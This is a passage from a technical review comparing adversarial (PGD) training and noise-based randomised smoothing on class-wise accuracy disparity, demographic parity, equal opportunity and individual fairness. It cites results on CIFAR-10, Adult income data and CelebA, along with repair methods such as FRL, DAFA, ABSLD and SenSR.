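| 0.12 | 0% and 100% | 67.8% and 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0% and 72% | 55.4% and 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0% and 98% | 42.4% and 81.9% |
| 1.00 | not reported | 20.8% and 72.8% |

With ordinary training and σ = 0.50, more than three-quarters of the classes had 0% accuracy. One class can still score 98% if the network assigns almost every noisy image to that class.

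Noise training repairs much of this damage because it enlarges the decision regions of compact classes. Examples in a compact class lie close together, so when noise spreads them across the boundary, they outnumber the other class's examples there. Noise training favoured the compact class in the one-dimensional example for the same reason. Training noise and voting noise have opposite effects on compact classes, but the effects need not cancel.

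Mohapatra and colleagues prove this with datasets in which one class sits at a single point and the other is split in two. Suppose class A is at 0 and makes up half the data, while class B has 45% of the data at −1 and 5% at 9. After training with noise of standard deviation 3, the best classifier labels −1 as A, because the noise makes the two neighbouring groups overlap and A's is larger. Taking a majority vote over copies of the input with the same noise does not help, since about 55% of the noisy copies of −1 are still labelled A. Class A ends with 100% accuracy and class B with 10%, although an ordinary classifier could separate them perfectly.

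Increasing the number of noisy copies of each image averaged over during training gave only limited improvement. At σ = 0.50, the weakest class had 46% accuracy with one copy, 52% with 25, and 0% with 50. Extra copies make the estimate of the average loss more precise without changing the objective, so the drop to 0% probably comes from that particular training run. Mohapatra and colleagues instead see it as a sign of a more fundamental problem with noise training.

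The theorem on enclosed regions also has a practical limit. They calculate that a class whose region lies within the ball spanned by the training images loses every certificate once σ passes about 0.71. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified many CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.00, so noise training must extend the regions well beyond the range of real images. This is possible because noisy pixel values can be lower than black or higher than white.

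Random changes to training images can affect classes unequally, even without an inner maximisation. According to *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in 2022 that ordinary cropping and colour changes during ImageNet training can have class-dependent effects. For example, a random colour change could remove what distinguishes a lemon from a lime but do little harm to a picture of a bus.

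### Solver strength, budget and lost accuracy

If stronger training lowers average accuracy, we should expect some increase in disparity because there are more errors to distribute, a possibility Xu and colleagues raise. One way to check this is to divide the weakest class's clean error by the average clean error, and the table gives this ratio for CIFAR-10. The ratios in the smoothing rows are approximate because they combine average errors from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter with class results from Mohapatra and colleagues, who used different networks.

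| Training | Average clean error | Weakest class's clean error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| TRADES, weak penalty | 14.6% | 31.2% | 2.1 |
| PGD | 16.2% | 34.8% | 2.1 |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 19.6% | 39.1% | 2.0 |
| Noise and voting, σ = 0.12 | 17% | 32.2% | 1.9 |
| Noise and voting, σ = 0.25 | 23% | 44.6% | 1.9 |
| Noise and voting, σ = 0.50 | 34% | 57.6% | 1.7 |
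| Noise and voting, σ = 1.00 | 53% | 79.2% | 1.5 |

Under every method, the weakest class has about twice the average error until the average becomes very large. PGD training, which uses gradient search, and smoothing at σ = 0.12, which uses random noise, have similar average error and similar error on the weakest class. On CIFAR-10, disparity in clean accuracy across classes therefore follows the overall loss of clean accuracy much more closely than the choice between noise and search.

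This regularity does not always hold. On SVHN, PGD training raised the same ratio from 1.4 to 1.7, so the hardest digit suffered a disproportionate loss of accuracy. Low average accuracy can also occur with less disparity, as the repairs described below show.

Differences in robust accuracy between classes are harder to compare across methods because they depend on the measure. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored 17 published robust CIFAR-10 models using a measure based on each model's confidence in the correct class relative to the others. Cats were the weakest class for 13 models and dogs for the other four. Models with a higher average score tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

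The paper also reports the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average and tends to be lower for models with higher scores. The score also reflects confidence as well as robustness. One model with 74.5% robust accuracy had an average score of 0.11 and a gap between classes of 0.12, while another with 72.9% had an average score of 0.49 and a gap of 0.43. Some of the apparent tension may therefore come from more confident models having larger scores for every class.

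There is much less evidence about solver strength. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance*, found substantial class disparity in networks trained with two single-step methods, so the disparity can arise without a multi-step search. They also found that classes can rank differently on clean and robust accuracy, as horses and frogs did on CIFAR-10, and as dogs and deer did. But they did not compare these networks with a matching one trained with multi-step PGD, and they added a penalty to one of the methods to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

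A literature search found no study that changes only the inner solver and reports accuracy for each class. The main tables in the benchmark by Pan and Yao give only averages over all classes. In the one-dimensional example, a solver that moved each input by only half the budget would put the boundary at −0.08 instead of 0.24. This suggests that a weaker solver should cause less disparity between classes, for the same reason that a smaller budget does. At 8/255, however, the best single-step methods find perturbations nearly as damaging as those from PGD, so the difference there may be small.

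*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after catastrophic overfitting, when the inner solver fails completely, a network loses almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. Robust accuracy is then near zero for every class, so it differs little between classes, as in an undefended network.

### Class-specific weights and budgets

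Most fixes keep PGD as the inner solver and change how much training each class receives. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), by Xu and colleagues, measures each class's errors on held-out images during training. If a class does much worse than average, FRL gives its loss more weight, enlarges its perturbation budget, or both. For deer, giving more weight to the robustness part of the loss made predictions harder to change but lowered clean accuracy. Enlarging the budget improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

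On CIFAR-10, the version that changed only the weights had an average clean error of 16.0%, close to that of PGD training, but the weakest class's error fell to 22.5%, which is 1.4 times the average instead of 2.1 times. The version that changed both weights and budgets raised robust accuracy from 17.3% to 30.5% for the weakest class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average.

Ma and colleagues instead added the variance in adversarial loss between classes to the training objective, which had a smaller effect. At a training budget of 16/255, the variance in accuracy between classes under a C&W attack of the same size fell by about 12%, and average accuracy barely changed.

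DAFA, Lee and colleagues' method, moves weight to a hard class from the classes it resembles. If the network assigns "dog" an average probability of 0.2 on cat images and 0.5 on dog images, DAFA moves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of weight from dogs to cats. It repeats this for every pair of classes. The weights multiply both the clean loss and the perturbation budget, so this pair alone would raise the budget for cats from 8/255 to 8.8/255 and lower the budget for dogs to 7.2/255. Compared with TRADES, DAFA raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average by less than a percentage point. Changing only the loss weights gave 28.1% for the weakest class, and changing only the budgets gave 23.6%.

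*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the labels instead. Its method, ABSLD, trains a small network to match the output probabilities of a larger robust one. It sharpens these probabilities for hard classes, which strengthens the training signal, and smooths them for easy ones. The table shows the paper's results under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RSLAD also learns from a larger network but treats all classes alike.

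| Training | Average robust accuracy | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| FRL | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| DAFA | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| RSLAD | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 50.3% | 31.0% |

The fairest comparison for ABSLD is with RSLAD, relative to which it raised the weakest class's accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered the average by one point. Differences of a point or two between the repairs mean little, because with only 1,000 test images per class, the standard error at 30% accuracy is about 1.4 points.

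The choice of checkpoint may matter too. Zhao and colleagues kept the weights with the best combination of average and weakest-class robustness, and TRADES then reached 25.9% on its weakest class. Lee and colleagues averaged over the last five epochs and got 21.3%, although they also used a different attack. Checking the weakest class before deciding which weights to keep may therefore provide part of the benefit of a repair without changing the training.

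None of these methods makes all classes close to equally robust, and the disparity is worse with more classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack after PGD training averaged 21.8% over all 100 classes but 2.3% over the weakest ten. After ABSLD, the averages were 25.4% and 5.6%.

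## How do the two affect protected groups and similar individuals?

Class disparity compares the classes a model predicts, such as cats and cars. When the inputs describe people, it matters more whether the model treats men and women, or two similar applicants, alike.

Two common measures compare groups. The demographic parity difference is the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts the favourable outcome. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in their true-positive rates, meaning how often the model predicts the favourable outcome for people who actually have it.

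*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) reports results for the Adult dataset of census records, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary logistic regression predicts a high income for 26.2% of men and 7.3% of women, a demographic parity difference of 18.95 percentage points. It correctly identifies 61.6% of the high-earning men and 49.4% of the high-earning women, an equal opportunity difference of 12.2 points.

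The reported rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data are high earners. A perfect classifier would therefore have an equal opportunity difference of zero but a demographic parity difference of 20 points. An identity that Rivas and Frank derive connects the two measures:

$$\text{DPD}=\pi_m\,\text{EOpp}+(1-\pi_m)(\text{FPR}_m-\text{FPR}_w)+(\pi_m-\pi_w)(\text{TPR}_w-\text{FPR}_w)$$

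DPD is the demographic parity difference, and EOpp is the equal opportunity difference. The subscripts m and w stand for men and women, π is the share of high earners, and TPR is the true-positive rate. FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of low earners for whom the model predicts a high income. For the logistic regression, the three terms are about 3.8, 5.6 and 9.5 points, so half of the parity difference comes from the difference in real incomes.

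Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues defined in 2012, compares people instead of groups. It requires that

$$D\big(h(x_1),h(x_2)\big)\le K\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

for every pair of people, where h is the model, D measures how different its outputs are, d measures how different the people are for the task at hand, and K is a constant. If sex should not count, two people who differ only in sex are at distance zero and must get the same output. A model that picked the best-qualified tenth of men and a random tenth of women would have no demographic parity difference, but it would violate individual fairness.

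### PGD training on income data

Rivas and Frank trained logistic regressions and small networks with 64 hidden units, and repeated each experiment with three random splits of the data. They left sex out of the inputs and used it only to measure and control the gap between men and women. The attacker could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. The attack maximised the ordinary loss and was not designed to widen the gap.

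The table shows results without an attack and under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on high earners and accuracy on everyone else. The "parity budget" rows show PGD training with an added limit on group differences.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity difference, clean | Parity difference, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
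| Logistic, ordinary | 76.45% | 64.12% | 18.95 | 23.85 |
| Logistic, PGD | 74.02% | 71.88% | 18.48 | 19.18 |
| Logistic, PGD with parity budget | 69.14% | 67.30% | 9.13 | 9.17 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.27% | 62.75% | 18.64 | 24.22 |
| Network, PGD | 77.53% | 74.20% | 18.30 | 18.89 |
| Network, PGD with parity budget | 74.32% | 71.09% | 10.04 | 9.59 |

The attack widened the parity difference of the ordinary models by about five points, mainly by making them misclassify low earners as high earners, which happened more often to men. The logistic regression's false-positive rate, calculated from the group rates, rose from 10% to 27% for men and from 2% to 7% for women. PGD training removed 85.7% of the increase in parity difference for logistic regression and 89.5% for the network. It barely changed the parity difference on clean data, as expected from an objective that has no term for groups.

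The inner solver in these experiments took ten steps of 0.01 from the original input, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, although the budget allowed 0.3. The models still withstood test attacks that used the full 0.3. For logistic regression, the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so the ten steps solve the inner maximisation exactly for a budget of 0.10. The benefit therefore came from solving the problem exactly, or nearly so for the network, at a budget of 0.10 rather than at 0.3.

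A single gradient step would probably have worked as well as ten-step PGD. Against the ordinary models, FGSM and ten-step PGD gave identical results for logistic regression, and their attack success differed by less than 0.1 points for the network. Random draws might also have been competitive, since with six inputs a random corner has a 1 in 64 chance of exactly maximising a linear loss, but Rivas and Frank did not train any model on noise.

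A control experiment showed that the perturbations must be kept up to date during training. A new model was trained on the clean data and ten attacked copies of it, all made using a fixed ordinary model. Under the strongest attack, the new model's balanced accuracy was 29.6% for logistic regression and 4.5% for the network, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

### Equal opportunity can get worse

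PGD training looks less favourable on equal opportunity. For logistic regression on clean data, it lowered the true-positive rate by 4 points for men and 9 points for women, which widened the equal opportunity difference from 12.2 to 17.3 points. Under the strongest attack, PGD training raised the true-positive rate for both sexes, but more for men. In all six paired runs, the difference was 0.9 to 3.8 points larger than after ordinary training.

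This fits a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas. According to Rivas and Frank, that study showed that adversarial training can increase unfairness on the same dataset, as measured by a metric based on equalised odds, which compares both true-positive and false-positive rates between groups. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to, because PGD training can stabilise demographic parity under attack and still widen the gap in true-positive rates.

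Rivas and Frank added a constraint to PGD training to reduce the parity difference itself. The squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities on attacked training data must not exceed a budget τ. Whenever the model violates the constraint, the training procedure increases the penalty. A budget of 0.015 allows a difference of about 12 percentage points in average probability. The constraint roughly halved the difference in final yes-or-no predictions, although it does not directly limit that difference.

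The improvement came mostly from predicting fewer high incomes for men. In the logistic regression, the share of men predicted to earn more than $50,000 fell from 24.9% to 16.5%, while the share for women rose from 6.4% to 7.3%. The true-positive rate fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women, which reversed the equal opportunity difference from 17.3 points to −3.0. In the network, the difference went from 8.7 to −8.7.

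Tighter budgets made the reversal much larger. With τ at 0.005, the logistic regression had a parity difference of only 0.25 points under attack, but an equal opportunity difference of −19.9 points. Its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, lower than the ordinary model's under the same attack.

The identity makes some reversal unavoidable, because its three terms must cancel when the parity difference is zero. The last term is positive whenever men are more often high earners and the model does better than chance on women. Women must then have a higher true-positive rate than men, a higher false-positive rate, or both. The budget at which equal opportunity reverses is uncertain, since the results varied by about five points between runs. Rivas and Frank did not apply the parity budget to ordinary training, so it is unclear whether adversarial training makes the trade-off better or worse.

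### Unequal robustness

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be easier to fool on one of them. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. They measure it by the share of each group that the model classifies correctly and lies more than a given distance from the decision boundary. In their illustration, a classifier labels every point correctly, but an attacker limited to a fixed perturbation size can change its answer on 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other.

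The length of a successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, and randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. Researchers using these bounds on object photographs and two datasets of faces found, in almost all cases, that some subgroups were less robust than others, including some based on race or gender. The bounds can be loose, and if an attack happens to work less well on one group, that group will look more robust than it is.

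On the Adult data, predictions were less robust for men than for women. The strongest attack changed 18.9% of the ordinary logistic regression's correct predictions for men and 6.3% of those for women. PGD training reduced these figures to 3.3% and 0.7%. The gap fell from 12.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio of the men's figure to the women's rose from three to nearly five.

An attacker can also target the fairness measure directly. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which a small perturbation of face photographs raised the difference in true-positive rate between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. Ordinary adversarial training is designed to defend only accuracy, but it also slowed the growth of such differences on four datasets, and larger training budgets slowed it more.

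The two kinds of attack overlap, which explains this result. An attacker widens the parity difference by raising the scores of the advantaged group and lowering those of the disadvantaged group. An attacker causes errors by raising the scores of people whose true label is negative and lowering those of people whose true label is positive. Both attacks move scores in the same direction for advantaged people with negative labels and disadvantaged people with positive ones. For everyone else they move scores in opposite directions, and the theoretical link between the two kinds of robustness is weaker.

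*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) argues that making a model fairer makes it easier to attack. In the Adult results, adding the parity budget instead slightly lowered the attack's success rate for both types of model, although it also lowered accuracy.

### Noise that hides an attribute

Noise-based fairness methods often have a different purpose from noise training. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses noise to stop a classifier from relying on a sensitive attribute such as gender. It adds two small trainable branches to a pretrained vision transformer. One learns features for the task, such as detecting a smile, and the other learns features that reveal the sensitive attribute. The method limits the length of the sensitive features, adds Gaussian noise to them, and gives both sets to the classifier. The training loss also penalises the parity difference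 and any overlap between the branches.

The table shows results for two tasks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The sensitive attribute was gender for predicting smiling and age for predicting big noses.

| Version | Smiling, accuracy | Smiling, parity difference | Big nose, accuracy | Big nose, parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measures | 89.6% | 16.4 | 81.2% | 30.8 |
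| Parity penalty only | 91.4% | 11.1 | 80.7% | 22.2 |
| Parity penalty and two separated branches | 92.5% | 12.3 | 83.2% | 27.2 |
| The same with noise | 93.1% | 9.1 | 83.4% | 22.9 |

Noise reduced the parity difference by three to four points with everything else unchanged. However, some of the information it removed had been brought in by the sensitive branch. On the big-nose task, the parity penalty alone gave about the same parity difference and a smaller equal opportunity difference (11.6 points against 17.3), though with lower accuracy.

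Noise that imitates an attack is small and covers the whole input, and the model should learn to give the same answer despite it. Noise that hides an attribute must be large compared with the signal and target the features that carry the attribute. In linear regression, adding noise of variance η² to a standardised feature that is uncorrelated with the others divides its weight by 1 + η². Uniform noise of up to 0.1 standard deviations lowers the weight by 0.3%, while noise with a standard deviation of 3 lowers it by 90%. If other features are correlated with the hidden one, the model can shift weight to them, which is why Tang and colleagues also need the parity penalty.

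The noise must also stay on when the model is in use, whereas ordinary noise training removes it. This creates a weakness if someone can see several noisy versions of the same features. A separate network identified a person's gender 99% of the time from the clean sensitive features, but only 52% of the time from the full set of features with noise, which is about the same as guessing. When Tang and colleagues averaged the sensitive features over 50 noise draws, its accuracy rose to 92.5%.

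Even the 52% understates how much information about gender remains. The full set includes the task features, from which another network identified gender 68% of the time, so an observer who ignored the noisy part would do at least that well.

The contrast between noise and PGD training for protected groups rests on separate studies. Rivas and Frank did not train a model with noise, and Tang and colleagues did not train one with PGD. The two papers also use different data and different kinds of noise. To compare the methods directly, one could train copies of the same income classifier with noise, FGSM and PGD at the same budget and report the rates for each group.

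### Searching for the worst similar person

Individual fairness fits the form of adversarial training closely. Instead of looking for the worst small change to an image, the inner maximisation looks for a comparable person whom the model treats badly. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, turned this into a training method called SenSR. For each person x_i with label y_i, it solves

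$$\max_{x}\ L(\theta,x,y_i)-\lambda\,d(x,x_i)^2$$

and trains the model on the result. The distance d ignores changes along chosen sensitive directions, so the search can move freely along those and pays a price λ for any other change. The algorithm adjusts λ to keep the average squared distance within a budget. The search itself resembles PGD.

The Adult experiment used three sensitive directions: sex, race, and the combination of other features that best predicts sex. Yurochkin and colleagues tested individual fairness by copying each person's record and changing only the demographic entries. One test compared a husband with an otherwise identical wife, and another the four combinations of sex and race, both recorded as binary. The last column gives the typical gap between men and women in how often the model correctly identifies each income class.

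| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction for husband and wife | Same prediction for all four combinations | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 17.9 points |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 14.5 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 8.2 points |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 6.8 points |

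SenSR improved both individual and group fairness but lowered balanced accuracy by four points. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second one that predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output. It halved the gap between the sexes, but it reduced individual fairness by making predictions for otherwise identical people less consistent.

The effect of a worst-case search depends heavily on how it measures distance. Yurochkin and colleagues also trained a network to label words as positive or negative, then measured how differently it scored names typical of white and Black Americans. The gap was 7.0 after ordinary training. A worst-case search that used Euclidean distance reduced it to 3.9, and SenSR reduced it to 0.3, with the same accuracy of 94%. The Euclidean search left much of the gap because it looked mostly at changes unrelated to names.

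A distance can also be too specific. When the sensitive directions came from the same names used in the test, the gap fell further, to 0.1. But the scores for "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food" differed by 1.1, compared with 0.2 when the directions came from a broad list of baby names.

The strength of the solver may matter less here. If comparable people differ only in recorded sex and race, there are four versions of each person, and trying all four solves the inner maximisation exactly. With three continuous directions, random draws might also do well, as they did for rotations and translations, but Yurochkin and colleagues did not compare their search with random draws.

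An attack that targets only accuracy can miss unfair treatment, because the model may stay right about one person while changing its answer for a similar one. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Input Perturbations to Robust Accurate Fairness*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore search for perturbations that cause either errors or unfair treatment. On average over four datasets, only 22.4% of the perturbed cases still had a correct prediction that stayed the same when only sensitive attributes changed.

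### A guarantee from random smoothing

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, get individual fairness from noise, without any search. They apply randomised smoothing to a person's data, but report the share of noisy copies that receive each answer instead of only the most common one. If each feature i has a weight w_i in the distance, they give its Gaussian noise a variance of 1/(2πw_i). For any classifier with two possible answers, the reported probability p then satisfies

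$$|p(x_1)-p(x_2)|\le\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_{1i}-x_{2i})^2}$$

for every pair of people. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.01 needs noise with a standard deviation of 4, and two people who differ by 1 in that feature alone will get probabilities at most 0.1 apart. A weight of zero would need infinite noise, which amounts to deleting the feature.

This bound is the same for every input, whereas the certified radius varies from image to image. Yeom and Fredrikson estimate the probabilities from 100,000 noisy copies. For any given pair of people, the bound then has about a 99.98% chance of holding to within 0.01.

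The guarantee covers only probabilities, so similar people can still get opposite decisions. If a bank approves everyone above 50%, it accepts an applicant at 50.1% and rejects one at 49.9%. SenSR trains on the loss against the correct label, so it also rewards accuracy for comparable people. But its objective limits only the average loss, which can be low even when a few individuals are treated badly.

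Smoothing with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy only slightly in Yeom and Fredrikson's tests. On four datasets, including Adult, the smoothed networks were roughly as accurate as a logistic regression or more accurate. The clearest gain was in detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, where the unsmoothed network had 96.6% accuracy and the logistic regression 82.2%. Smoothing lowered this network's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points with two of the three distances tested. These results do not show whether smoothing or SenSR is fairer, because the two papers use different distances and Yeom and Fredrikson do not report how often predictions change with sex or race.

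Yeom and Fredrikson measured the distance between people using weights taken from a logistic regression trained on the same data, so features that predict the outcome count as legitimate differences. If one of those features is a proxy for race or sex, the guarantee permits unequal treatment based on that feature.
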